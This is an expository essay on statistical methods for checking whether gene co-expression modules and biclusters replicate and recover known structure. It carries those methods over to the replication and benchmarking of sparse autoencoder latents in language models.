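If the same algorithm doesn't find a module with the same genes in a second dataset, the failure is hard to interpret. Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011), in *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, explain that either the genes no longer act together or the algorithm, with its current settings, grouped them differently. In a comparison of 18 human and 18 chimpanzee brain samples, one human module had 360 genes. Of these, 85 fell into one chimpanzee module, 52 into another and 27 into a third, while 155 belonged to no module. The module might be specific to humans, or different settings might have kept it whole.

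Their alternative searches for modules only in the first dataset, called the reference. The researcher takes a module's gene list, finds the same genes in the second dataset, called the test dataset, and measures whether they still behave like a module. In a comparison of male and female brains, three modules found in male samples had no counterpart among the modules found in female samples, yet this test gave moderate to strong evidence that all three were present in the female data.

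The direct test measures two properties. Density is how strongly the module's genes vary together in the test dataset. Connectivity is whether the pattern of strong and weak links between them is the same as before. This invented module of three genes shows that one can survive without the other:

| | Correlation A–B | Correlation A–C | Correlation B–C | Mean | Agreement with reference pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
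| Reference | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| Test dataset 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Test dataset 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −1 |

In the first test dataset, the links are half as strong as in the discovery data but keep exactly the same order. In the second, their strength is unchanged but their order is reversed.

Langfelder and colleagues found a similar pattern in real tissue, using 24 genes that GO links to making cholesterol and female mouse liver as the reference. Male liver strongly preserved the module. In fat tissue, the genes' density was negligible, but their connectivity was moderately preserved. Muscle and brain showed no evidence of either. Because the gene list came from GO, a second search would have had no module to find, but the direct test could still compare the tissues.

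### From seven statistics to one score

Langfelder and colleagues measure density in four ways and connectivity in three. Several of these measures use the module's eigengene, a weighted average of its genes' expression profiles that captures as much of their variation as possible. A gene's membership is its correlation with the eigengene. Adjacency is the strength of the link between two genes, usually their correlation raised to a power so that weak correlations count for little.

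To find out what chance would produce, the program shuffles the module labels among the genes of the test dataset and recalculates each statistic, many times over. If μ is the average of the shuffled values and σ their standard deviation, then

Z = (observed value − μ) / σ

The program takes the median Z of the density statistics and the median Z of the connectivity statistics, then averages the two:

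Zsummary = (Zdensity + Zconnectivity) / 2

The numbers below are invented for a module of 50 genes.

| Statistic in the test dataset | Type | Observed | μ | σ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | density | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 14 |
| Variance explained by the eigengene | density | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 12 |
| Mean adjacency | density | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Mean membership | density | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 8 |
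| Agreement of pairwise correlations | connectivity | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Agreement of memberships | connectivity | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Agreement of genes' total link strength | connectivity | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | 3 |

Zdensity is 11, halfway between 10 and 12, and Zconnectivity is 4, so Zsummary, their average, is 7.5. Langfelder and colleagues suggest reading a Zsummary above 10 as strong evidence of preservation, 2 to 10 as weak to moderate evidence, and below 2 as no evidence. The module's score therefore counts as weak to moderate evidence, which obscures that its genes clearly still vary together while their internal pattern is less certain. The researchers recommend looking at the separate statistics for this reason.

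The cut-offs came from simulations, and Langfelder and colleagues call them rough guidelines, but later users have treated them as firmer. *Representation Methods of Transcriptomics with Applications in Neuroimmune Biology* gives them as the standard convention and labels a module with a score of 2 or less as not preserved. That is a stronger conclusion than finding no evidence of preservation, which could happen just because the module or dataset was small.

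Z depends heavily on module size. Suppose the mean adjacency of a 25-gene module is 0.30, against a shuffled average of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, for a Z of 4. A 100-gene module has 4,950 pairs of genes instead of 300. If the pairs were independent, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.012 and the same adjacency would give a Z of about 16. Real pairs are not independent, but larger modules still tend to score higher. As with enrichment p-values, the larger module's higher score is stronger evidence that something is preserved, but it doesn't mean that the module is better preserved.

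To compare modules, Langfelder and colleagues therefore propose the medianRank. It ranks the modules on each observed statistic, then averages each module's median rank on the density statistics and its median rank on the connectivity statistics. A lower medianRank means better preservation. The table compares two of the seven human brain modules in the chimpanzee data. The yellow module contains genes most active in the caudate nucleus, an evolutionarily old region, and the 360-gene blue module contains genes most active in the cortex.

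| | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the eigengene | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Z for variance explained | 22 | 4.6 |
| Z for mean adjacency | 62 | 2.2 |
| Agreement of pairwise correlations | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Agreement of genes' total link strength | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Agreement of memberships | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| medianRank | 1 | 6 |

The yellow module is better preserved than the blue module on every measure, but blue has the smaller p-value for agreement in total link strength (6 × 10⁻³³ against 9 × 10⁻²⁹) because it has more genes.

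A medianRank only compares modules with each other, so one of ten modules would rank first even if none were preserved. It is also easy to misread. *Weighted gene co-expression network analysis of the salt-responsive transcriptomes*, a study of microalgae, states that lower values mean stronger preservation, but then classifies modules with a medianRank below 8 as not preserved.

### What the shuffled labels leave out

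Shuffling the labels compares the module with random groups of genes, so the test shares a weakness with the enrichment test. Random groups have little co-expression, so any set of genes that varies together in the new data will score higher than they do, whatever the reason.

The program also scores a random sample of all the genes, called gold, and the genes that belong to no module, called grey. If either group scores above 2, a cut-off of 2 is too lenient for that dataset.

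The test dataset also has to be independent. In *Integrated network analysis and logistic regression modeling identify stage-specific genes*, Randhawa and Acharya (2015) merged seven datasets on oral cancer and built modules from 347 tumour samples. They then calculated preservation scores in 100 random samples from the merged data and in the individual source datasets. These scores measure stability, because every test sample had helped to define the modules. Consensus modules, which are built to be present in several datasets at once, have the same limitation. Langfelder and colleagues used them as a positive control to see how high the statistics go when preservation is guaranteed.

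Testing modules on an independent dataset exposes many false ones. In mouse livers, the preservation statistics identified modules that existed only because of a few outlying measurements.

### The in-group proportion

Amy Kapp and Robert Tibshirani proposed a different test in 2007 for clusters of either genes or samples. Kapp and Tibshirani, in *Package 'clusterRepro'*, the manual for their software, describe the procedure, which for clusters of patients works like this:

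1. Average the expression profiles in each original cluster to get its centroid.
2. Assign each new patient to the centroid with which their profile correlates most strongly.
3. Find each new patient's nearest neighbour, the other new patient with the most similar profile.
4. For each group, calculate the share of patients whose nearest neighbour is in the same group.

The in-group proportion is the share of new patients assigned to a group whose nearest neighbour is also in that group. If 40 new patients are assigned to a group and 34 of them have their nearest neighbour in it, the proportion is 0.85. The centroids used to assign patients come from the old data, but the neighbours all come from the new data, so a high value means that the old boundaries run through sparsely populated parts of the new dataset.

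The in-group proportion depends heavily on group size. If 95% of the patients land in one group, that group's proportion will be about 0.95 even when neighbours are random. Kapp and Tibshirani therefore calculate a p-value by repeatedly permuting the centroids within the region that the original centroids span and reclassifying the patients each time. *CoINcIDE*, a later method for finding patient subtypes across many datasets, uses the same kind of null distribution to match clusters between datasets.

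The in-group proportion does not measure connectivity. For the cholesterol genes, it was high and nearly constant in every tissue, so it could not show that male liver resembled female liver more than brain did. Langfelder and colleagues also graded the methods from 1 to 4 in seven simulated scenarios. Zsummary averaged 3.4, the medianRank 3.7 and the in-group proportion 2.3. However, they designed the scenarios themselves, and two scenarios preserved connectivity without density, which the in-group proportion cannot detect. The in-group proportion earned the top grade for strongly preserved clusters, and its correlation with Zsummary was 0.97 in the human and chimpanzee brains, where the modules were clusters.

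In *A Scalable Permutation Approach Reveals Replication and Preservation Patterns of Network Modules* (2016), Ritchie, Watts and colleagues developed a faster permutation test for large datasets. They used it to identify gene networks associated with body weight across several mouse tissues, and communities of gut microbes preserved between men and women.

### Mixtures of cells

A researcher can still misinterpret a module that passes all of these tests. Tissue samples contain several types of cell, in proportions that vary between samples. Suppose two genes are active only in neurons, and their activity within neurons is unrelated. A sample that is 60% neurons will contain more messenger RNA from both genes than one that is 40% neurons. Across many samples, levels of the two RNAs will rise and fall together. The same pattern will appear in samples from another hospital, because those also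 vary in their share of neurons.

Farahbod and Pavlidis (2020), in *Untangling the effects of cellular composition on coexpression analysis*, found that variation in cellular composition accounts for much of the co-expression in brain and blood, including the formation of clusters. They conclude that this variation, rather than regulation within cells, produces the dominant signal in both tissues and probably in other complex tissues. A module of neuronal genes would also do well on the earlier checks, because it would be stable under resampling and enriched for synaptic GO terms. The module would be real, but its genes would not necessarily share a regulatory programme.

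Cell-type composition can also hide relationships. Farahbod and Pavlidis found in single-cell data that the genes NRGN and CALM3 are highly correlated within excitatory neurons. NRGN is active only in those neurons, whereas CALM3 is also active in inhibitory ones. In whole tissue the two genes were still correlated, but too weakly to be linked in the network, which kept only the top 0.5% of correlations.

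The human and chimpanzee comparison has a related limitation. It used three samples from each of six brain regions, and the modules largely consist of genes that are most active in particular regions. A module of cerebellum genes will reappear in any dataset that includes samples from the cerebellum and other regions. Langfelder and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from mixtures of cells, which could obscure relationships within cells.

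Disease studies face the same problem, because disease can change the mix of cells. *Common gene expression signatures in Parkinson's disease* reports that differences in cell composition significantly confound expression differences in patients' brain tissue. If a disease kills neurons in every group of patients, lower expression of neuronal genes will replicate across studies even if the surviving neurons regulate those genes normally.

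One remedy is to correct each correlation for the proportion of the relevant cells. *Multi‐omics integration and machine learning identify an ACKR1+ endothelial cell‐based lactate‐immune signature*, a study of arterial plaques, does this with partial correlations. For genes G and H and a cell proportion P, the formula is

(r_GH − r_GP × r_HP) / √((1 − r_GP²)(1 − r_HP²))

where r is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. If each gene correlates with the proportion at 0.9 and the genes have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.81, and the formula correctly gives zero.

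But researchers usually have to estimate the proportion from the expression data. If the estimate correlates with the true proportion at only 0.8, each gene's correlation with it drops to about 0.72 and the formula gives 0.61, so most of the spurious correlation remains. Farahbod and Pavlidis report mixed results from their attempt at correction. *Not every estimate counts*, an evaluation of such estimates in brain tissue, warns that adjustment may not be enough when composition and disease are severely confounded.

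Measuring one cell type at a time is safer. The plaque study also recalculated its correlations within a single type of endothelial cell. *A comprehensive analysis on preservation patterns of gene co-expression networks* (Ray, Hossain and colleagues, 2017) compared modules across six brain regions affected by Alzheimer's disease, using samples of roughly 500 pyramidal neurons each, cut from tissue with a laser. Cell-type proportions should vary far less in such samples than in whole tissue.

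### Batches and random signatures

Technical effects can be larger than biological ones. When Randhawa and Acharya combined their seven datasets without correction, the samples grouped by experiment and type of microarray instead of by tumour and normal tissue. Replication in another laboratory helps rule out an effect peculiar to one batch, but does little to rule out a technical problem that laboratories share. For example, if surgeons everywhere freeze tumours more slowly than normal tissue, genes whose RNA decays quickly will form a module in every dataset.

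Breast cancer research offers an especially clear example of a confounder that replicates. Many studies took a gene signature, a set of genes associated with some process in cells or animals, and showed that its activity in tumours predicted how long patients survived. They presented this as evidence that the process matters in human cancer. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) showed that signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal, also predicted outcome.

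They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of genes of the same size. Twenty-eight did not predict outcome significantly better than random sets, and 11 predicted it worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with outcome.

Cell division explains these associations. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and more than half of the genes measured in breast tumours correlated with a marker of proliferation, so almost any large set of genes contains many that track growth. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the expression data for proliferation, the associations nearly vanished. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not have the same effect, because so many other genes also track proliferation.

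The random signatures exposed the problem because they shared the confounder with the published signatures but lacked the proposed mechanism. Testing on a second group of patients would not have exposed it, since fast-growing tumours are dangerous in that group too.

### Three ways to replicate a latent

For neural networks, replication can mean testing a latent on new text, training a new SAE on different text, or looking in a different model. These targets keep different things fixed:

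| Target | Held fixed | Changed | What can be compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | model and SAE | text | the same numbered latent's activity, description and effects |
| New SAE | model and layer | SAE and its training text | directions, and activity on a common text |
| New model | the text used for the comparison | model and SAE | activity on that text, and relationships among latents |

The first case is most like carrying a gene list to a new dataset, because the latent keeps the same index. A researcher could apply Langfelder's statistics directly, treating latents as genes and passages as samples, to test whether a group of latents that were active together in news articles are also active together in legal contracts.

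Some scores will change even if the latent does not. In the original training text, 81% of the tokens that activated the Arabic-script latent were in Arabic script. Suppose Arabic is ten times rarer in a new text, and the latent responds to Arabic and non-Arabic tokens at exactly the same rates as before. Arabic will now account for only about 30% of its active tokens. In an Arabic newspaper, the figure would be close to 100%. A replication should therefore report separately how often the latent responds when the concept is present and how often it responds when the concept is absent. (A proposed circuit also needs testing on new prompts.)

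Testing a latent's description on new text can show that the description holds beyond the discovery sample, but not that the SAE divided the model's activity in the right way, because the test uses the same SAE.

### A new SAE trained on different text

Two SAEs for the same layer of the same model share an activation space, so a researcher can compare the directions of their latents. But an SAE trained on children's stories may have no latent for legal citations, even if the model represents them, because the stories contain almost no examples. This is similar to a second search failing to find a module. The researcher can run the first SAE, which has the legal-citation latent, on legal text to check whether the latent's direction is still active.

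An SAE can change depending on which activations are selected to train it, even when they all come from the same stream of text. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that favours activation vectors far from those already chosen. For Gemma-2-2B, the 5 million vectors it selected were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream. Across all their models and settings, SAEs trained with this method had better description scores than those trained with random selection in 79% of matched comparisons, but they generally reconstructed the activations less well. A difference between SAEs trained on two corpora could therefore come from a few unusual vectors in one corpus rather than from its general subject matter.

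To measure the effect of the text, a researcher needs a baseline for the disagreement that a new seed causes on its own. One design uses three SAEs:

- SAE 1 uses text A and seed 1.
- SAE 2 uses text A and seed 2.
- SAE 3 uses text B and seed 2.

If 60% of SAE 1's latents have a match in SAE 2 but only 40% have one in SAE 3, the change of text has lowered the match rate by 20 percentage points. Without SAE 2, the researcher might attribute all of the 60% that have no match in SAE 3 to the text. Repeating the design with more seeds would show whether the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs. Since each corpus will omit some topics, the researcher should compare the activity of matched latents on a third text that covers the topics of both.

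### Matching latents across models

Researchers can match latents across two models by running both on the same text and pairing latents that are active in the same places. They cannot compare directions in the two models directly, because the models' neurons do not correspond. If the models divide text into different tokens, researchers first have to align the latents' activity by word or character.

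Bricken and colleagues used this method to find the Arabic-script latent's counterpart in a second small model. The two latents had a correlation of 0.91. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a transformer and a Mamba model, which processes text in sequence without the transformer's attention, and reported that most latents in the two models were similar.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, went on to compare whole sets of latents. They paired latents by activity, then measured whether the relationships among the directions in one model resembled those in the other. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis, works as follows:

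1. In each model, calculate the similarity between every two latents' directions.
2. Line up the two lists of similarities, using the pairing between the models.
3. Calculate the correlation between the lists.

If the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close together and far from the latent for "lawsuit" in both models, the correlation will be high, even though the two spaces have different axes. Langfelder's method uses the same calculation to measure the agreement of pairwise correlations, but with genes instead of latents. Shuffling the pairing provides a null distribution, as shuffling the module labels does for gene modules.

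Lan and colleagues found high similarity across several language models. Ghosh and colleagues cite this result alongside the poor agreement between individual latents from different seeds. The two findings are compatible because sets of latents can have a similar overall arrangement even if many individual latents have no close counterpart. A high score for the whole space is therefore little help in determining whether a particular latent exists in another model.

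A more recent approach trains a single dictionary on several models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this for vision networks in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. Each latent has a direction in every model, so features don't need to be matched across models. But these latents resemble consensus modules in that all the models were used to discover them, so replication requires another model that was not used.

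### Agreement that comes from the text

Models trained on similar text may agree because of the text and not because they compute alike. Wang and colleagues compared models with different architectures, but both were trained on the same corpus, the Pile, so the comparison doesn't rule out this explanation. Similar latent geometry may also come from the text, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar directions in any model that learns to predict text. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" should be close together even in models that work very differently.

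Latents that respond to different things can also appear to match if those things usually occur together in the comparison text. Suppose a latent in one model responds to the word "plaintiff" and a latent in another responds to the format of legal citations. In 1,000 ordinary passages, 95 contain both, five contain only the word, five contain only a citation, and 895 contain neither. The correlation between the two latents is 0.94, well above most thresholds for a match, and adding more passages of the same kind would not change it.

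An obvious control, similar to the random signatures in the breast cancer work, is a copy of the second model with random weights and its own SAE. Work with SAEs on random transformers has shown that such networks preserve much of the structure in their input, so this one could easily have a latent for "plaintiff". If the first model's latents match those of the random network as well as they match those of the trained one, then similar activity on ordinary text is not evidence that the two trained models learned the same features.

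Comparison with a random model is not enough, because a trained model can beat a random one simply by having learned the same regularities from the same corpus. Another option is to predict each latent's activity from known properties of the text, such as the current word and topic, and correlate only the residuals. This is equivalent to adjusting for cell proportions, and it fails in the same way when the list of properties is incomplete or the properties are poorly measured.

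Researchers can separate the explanations with a control set of passages in which properties that usually occur together vary independently. In the legal example, a researcher could write 250 passages with both the word and a citation, 250 with only the word, 250 with only a citation and 250 with neither. The correlation between the two latents would then fall from 0.94 to zero, whereas two latents that respond to the same property would stay correlated.

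The researcher should then ablate each latent on these passages and compare the changes in the models' predictions, using wrongly paired latents as a baseline. Li's comparison of SAEs from different seeds used such a baseline within a single model. If the matched latents respond alike and have similar effects even though these passages break the usual associations, shared text statistics become a much less likely explanation for the match. The models could still compute those latents through different circuits.

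Varying the training text would test the influence of the corpus more directly. A researcher could train two architectures on each of two very different corpora and compare all four models on the same edited passages. If only models that share a corpus agree closely, the agreement comes from the text. If models that share an architecture but not a corpus also agree closely, the architecture or the task contributes. Training these models is affordable at small sizes but not at the largest, where training data also tend to overlap and are often secret.

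Someone who wants a list of concepts that models commonly learn from web text may not mind that the text explains the agreement between models. But using a latent in one model to locate a dangerous behaviour in another requires a match that holds on unusual inputs, because the behaviour may appear only on those inputs.

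## Checking methods against planted, curated and knockout answers

A module or latent can replicate across many datasets and still divide up the underlying structure incorrectly. To check for this, researchers need cases where they already know part of the answer. They can plant modules in artificial data, collect groups of genes that earlier experiments have linked to the same regulator, or disable a gene and look for its effects.

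### Recovery and relevance

In a simulation, a researcher plants modules in a matrix of random numbers and compares them with the modules that an algorithm returns. Most biclustering studies do this with two scores based on the Jaccard index. Recovery takes each planted module, finds its highest Jaccard index with any returned module, and averages the results. Relevance does the same in the other direction:

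recovery = (1/|P|) × Σ max J(p, r), summing over the planted modules p

relevance = (1/|R|) × Σ max J(p, r), summing over the returned modules r

Here P is the set of planted modules, R is the set of returned ones, and each maximum runs over the other set. Recovery falls when the algorithm misses planted modules, and relevance falls when it returns spurious ones. Suppose a researcher plants a heat-response module and a ribosome module, each with ten genes and none in common:

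| The algorithm returns | Recovery | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| only the heat-response module | 0.5 | 1 |
| both modules and 18 others with no planted genes | 1 | 0.1 |
| one module that merges the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ten exact copies of each module | 1 | 1 |

The last result gets a perfect score even though 18 of its 20 modules are redundant. Nicholls and Wallace avoid this with a measure called clustering error, which, despite its name, is 1 for a perfect result. It pairs planted and returned biclusters one to one, adds up the matrix cells that the pairs share, and divides by the number of cells that either set covers, counting a cell again each time a bicluster repeats it. The result with ten copies would score 0.1. The evaluation of *DeBi* used a consensus score that also penalises a mismatch in the number of biclusters.

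*Performance Evaluation and Enhancement of Biclustering Algorithms* (Dale, Nishimoto and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2018) tested eight algorithms on 119 artificial datasets. It calculated recovery and relevance from the genes alone, so a bicluster with the right genes and the wrong conditions could score perfectly. Both scores are necessary because algorithms that return many more biclusters than were planted tend to have high recovery and low relevance. For example, on one type of data with three to five planted biclusters, an algorithm called BicPAMS returned an average of 746.

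Dale and colleagues shortened such lists by keeping only each algorithm's most coherent biclusters, those whose genes or conditions rose and fell together most consistently. This raised the relevance of another algorithm, UniBic, by more than half but somewhat reduced its recovery. However, they set the number to keep at three times the true number of biclusters, and a biologist with real data would not know the true number. A coherent bicluster also need not be a planted one. OPSM ranked first for coherence on every type of dataset, but its average rank for recovery was seventh out of eight.

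### Simulations that share a method's assumptions

A researcher who plants a bicluster chooses the pattern its genes share, and this choice can determine which algorithm performs best. Padilha and Campello tested 15 algorithms on six patterns, each time planting one bicluster of 50 genes and 50 conditions in a 500-by-200 matrix.

| Planted pattern | Algorithms that recovered it |
|---|---|
| Constant values | Cheng and Church, CPB, xMotif |
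| Constant difference between genes (shift) | BBC, CPB, OPSM, Plaid |
| Constant ratio between genes (scale) | CPB |
| Shift and scale together | CPB |
| Uniformly high values | BiBit, Bimax, COALESCE, DeBi, FABIA, ISA, LAS, Plaid, QUBIC, Samba, xMotif |
| Overlapping layers (the plaid model) | none |

Eleven of the 15 algorithms would look good on a benchmark with only uniformly high blocks, but only CPB would look good on one with only scaled patterns. CPB groups genes by their correlation, which shifting and scaling don't affect.

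An algorithm can also fail to find a pattern that scores perfectly on its own criterion. Cheng and Church's algorithm searches for blocks with a low mean squared residue, and a block in which every value is 5 has a residue of zero. The algorithm misses this block because it starts from the whole matrix, where most values lie near zero. The rows and columns that contain the 5s therefore have the largest residues, and the algorithm deletes them first.

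Noise also changes how the methods rank. OPSM and xMotif found their patterns only in noise-free data, because a small disturbance can change the order of a gene's values or move a value into a different category.

Simulations often come from the developers of one of the competing algorithms. Padilha and Campello left out the popular artificial datasets of Prelić and colleagues, partly because these follow a model designed to test a predecessor of ISA. Dale and colleagues used a benchmark that first appeared in *UniBic*, and the UniBic algorithm had the best average rank for recovery, 1.3 against 2.8 for the runner-up. Only nine of the 119 datasets contained narrow biclusters, with many more genes than conditions, and OPSM performed best on those. Expression datasets usually have far more genes than conditions, so narrow biclusters may be the more realistic test.

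This kind of bias can arise in good faith. *UniBic* used six types of artificial data specifically to make the comparison fair, but developers tend to plant the structures they had in mind when they designed the algorithm.

An algorithm can still perform poorly on data that match its assumptions. Nicholls and Wallace built their artificial biclusters from a set of genes, a set of individuals and a set of tissues, which is exactly the structure that MultiCluster and SDA look for. Both had an accuracy of only 0.17 by clustering error.

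Those scores are low partly because the test was harder. Padilha and Campello planted at most five biclusters per dataset when they tested the 15 algorithms, and several algorithms scored above 0.8. Most of Nicholls and Wallace's datasets had 20, and some had as many as 400. Their most accurate algorithm, SSLB, averaged about 0.35, even though they set the number of biclusters for each algorithm using their knowledge of the true number. Real data appear to be harder still, since nearly all the algorithms they could compare reconstructed real expression data much less accurately than simulated data.

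### Artificial activations with known features

SAE researchers can plant features in much the same way. Korznikov and colleagues did so with independent features and found that most types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard benchmark with more of the structure that they expect in a language model. It generates each activation vector as follows:

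1. Start with a fixed list of 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions.
2. Choose which features are active, about 34 on average. Some are common and others rare, and some tend to occur together.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and "dog" excludes its sibling "bird".
4. Multiply each active direction by a random strength and add up the results.

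The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. They score directions with the same matching formula as PW-MCC, except that it compares an SAE with the true directions instead of with a second SAE. They score activity with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's active inputs that contain its feature, and recall is the share of the feature's inputs on which the latent is active. A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72.

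The best SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88, were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that the first few can reconstruct the input by themselves. They also matched the true directions best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain whatever the previous ones left over, reconstructed best but scored poorly on both directions and activity. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs got better at reconstruction but worse at recovering features, apparently because the method exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

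Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Every feature in it is a single direction by construction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails here is very unlikely to work on a real model. A good score is much weaker evidence that an SAE will work on a real model, because some features of real networks may not be single directions. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or their hierarchy.

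These simulation settings can change which method performs best. Ordinary ReLU SAEs matched the true directions best when the strength of each feature varied more. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the equally common features, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. Two reasonable simulations could therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about Matryoshka SAEs.

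Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their settings by pointing out that the benchmark reproduces several findings from real language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction. This makes the simulation more credible, but only for differences that researchers had already observed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. The results show that SAEs have trouble even when that assumption holds, but in a real network the assumption could also be wrong.

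### Modules from known regulation

Biologists have spent decades mapping which regulators, the proteins that switch genes on and off, control which genes in a few well-studied organisms. Saelens and colleagues used these maps to score 42 methods on seven real expression datasets, two from the bacterium *E. coli*, two from yeast and three from humans. They also used two simulated datasets.

They turned the maps of regulation into known modules in three ways, by grouping genes that shared at least one regulator, genes that had exactly the same regulators, or genes that were tightly connected in the network. For each definition, they calculated recovery and relevance, along with two scores that compare how often each pair of genes appears together in the known and returned modules.

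A raw score is hard to interpret because some sets of modules are easier to match than others. Saelens and colleagues therefore randomly exchanged the genes in the known modules 500 times, keeping the number, sizes and overlaps of the modules the same. They then divided each score by its average over the permuted versions. If a method has a recovery of 0.12 on the known modules and an average of 0.04 on the permuted ones, its normalised score is 3. They combined the four normalised scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. For example, three scores of 4 and one of 1 have an ordinary mean of 3.25 but a harmonic mean of 2.29. A method therefore cannot make up for poor relevance with excellent recovery.

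They also tested whether each method performed well only because it had been tuned to a particular dataset. They searched for the best settings on one dataset, then applied them to a dataset from another organism. Some methods, including self-organising maps, performed very differently after the switch, while others hardly changed. The best settings for simulated data usually differed from those for real data, so they never used one kind to tune methods for the other. SAE researchers who choose a sparsity level using artificial activations may have the same problem when they move to a real model.

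The best methods were all variants of independent component analysis. They scored highest whether or not the known modules overlapped, so handling overlap can't be their only advantage. But they needed many samples, and did worse than ordinary clustering on small datasets. Overall, biclustering methods did no better than clustering. Among them, those that look for constant or extreme values did best. Most of those that look for more complex patterns, such as shifts or shared orderings, scored about the same as permuted modules or worse, with FABIA the exception.

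The human results rely on a much weaker reference. Its developers inferred which genes each regulator controls, starting from DNA sequences in active regulatory regions. When Saelens and colleagues first scored the methods against this reference, none did better than random. They attributed this to false links in the reference and switched to a more lenient score, which checks whether each regulator's targets are enriched in at least one module. Their explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from the failure alone whether the reference or the methods were wrong.

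Even the good maps are incomplete, with more than half of the genes belonging to no known module. Saelens and colleagues removed these genes from the returned modules before scoring, because otherwise a method would lose points for correctly grouping a gene whose regulator nobody has identified. The scores therefore apply only to the well-mapped genes in each organism. The datasets covered very different conditions, and Saelens and colleagues caution that biclustering might do better where differences in expression are subtle.

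The known modules can also be used to check enrichment tests. In yeast, only 30–60% of them were enriched for a GO term. An algorithm that returned the known modules exactly would therefore have scored lower on an enrichment benchmark than one that returned a few large, heavily annotated groups.

### Concepts known to be present

The closest equivalent for a neural network is a concept that the researcher knows its activations contain. The researcher can check this by training a linear probe to predict a text's label from the whole activation vector, since the network may not represent everything that a person can see in the text. If the probe predicts the label on new texts, the activations contain the information, and a fair test of an SAE is whether a single latent captures it as well.

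Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the activations to detect their planted features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.97, against 0.88 for the best SAEs, so the features were easy to read from the activations and the SAEs had failed to separate them cleanly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites work that found the same shortfall in real language models. Another option is to test methods on a network trained on chess or Othello, because the moves determine exactly what is on every square.

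Scores vary less when the reference is larger. Chanin evaluated one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the seed of the evaluation. The accuracy of the best single latent had a standard deviation of 0.009 with five labelled datasets, and 0.001 with 113 datasets and more careful fitting of the probes.

Any list of concepts will be as incomplete as the map of yeast regulation, so a latent that matches nothing on the list may still be real. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and even networks with random weights preserve a good deal of information about their input without having learned to use it.

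### One hundred and six disabled genes

Knockouts provide an answer that does not depend on what earlier researchers chose to annotate, at least for the samples. Nicholls and Wallace used expression data from mice that each had one of 106 genes disabled. For most genes, the data included about three mice per tissue, in up to seven tissues. For each disabled gene, a successful algorithm should return a bicluster that contains the samples from the mice with that gene disabled and whose genes are enriched for a pathway that includes that gene.

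They scored the samples with F1, taking the best-matching bicluster for each disabled gene. They then checked whether that bicluster was enriched for a relevant pathway. These are the results for six algorithms on the full set of 1,143 samples:

| Algorithm | Match to tissues (F1) | Match to knockouts (F1) | Enriched for any pathway | Enriched for the relevant pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLB | 0.95 | 0.09 | 96% | 36% |
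| FABIA | 0.79 | 0.12 | 97% | 33% |
| SNMF | 0.87 | 0.05 | 92% | 45% |
| BicMix | 0.71 | 0.06 | 76% | 22% |
| nsNMF | 0.67 | 0.04 | 100% | 48% |
| Plaid | 0.64 | 0.04 | 100% | 43% |

Every bicluster from nsNMF and Plaid passed the ordinary enrichment test, but neither algorithm found the knockouts. Their F1 score of 0.04 is about what a bicluster of one whole tissue would get. If the seven tissues had equal numbers of samples, such a bicluster would have 163 samples. If it contained three of the 20 samples from a knockout, its F1 would be 2 × 3/(163 + 20) = 0.03. Nicholls and Wallace conclude that differences between tissues probably masked the effects of the missing genes.

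Nicholls and Wallace expected a high score in the last column to require a good match to both samples and genes, but the two algorithms scored 48% and 43% without matching the samples. Plaid returned only about four biclusters on average, so each was the best match for some 26 disabled genes. Broad pathways probably explain much of these scores. In one run, 145 of nsNMF's 200 biclusters were enriched for "Metabolism", which would count as relevant for any disabled gene in that pathway. Nicholls and Wallace also kept only the 4,444 genes that share a pathway with at least one disabled gene, which they warn raises all the enrichment scores.

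A simple control would be to pair each disabled gene with the bicluster that best matched a different disabled gene, then count the relevant pathways again. If nsNMF still scored close to 48%, its original score would not be evidence that it had detected the knockouts.

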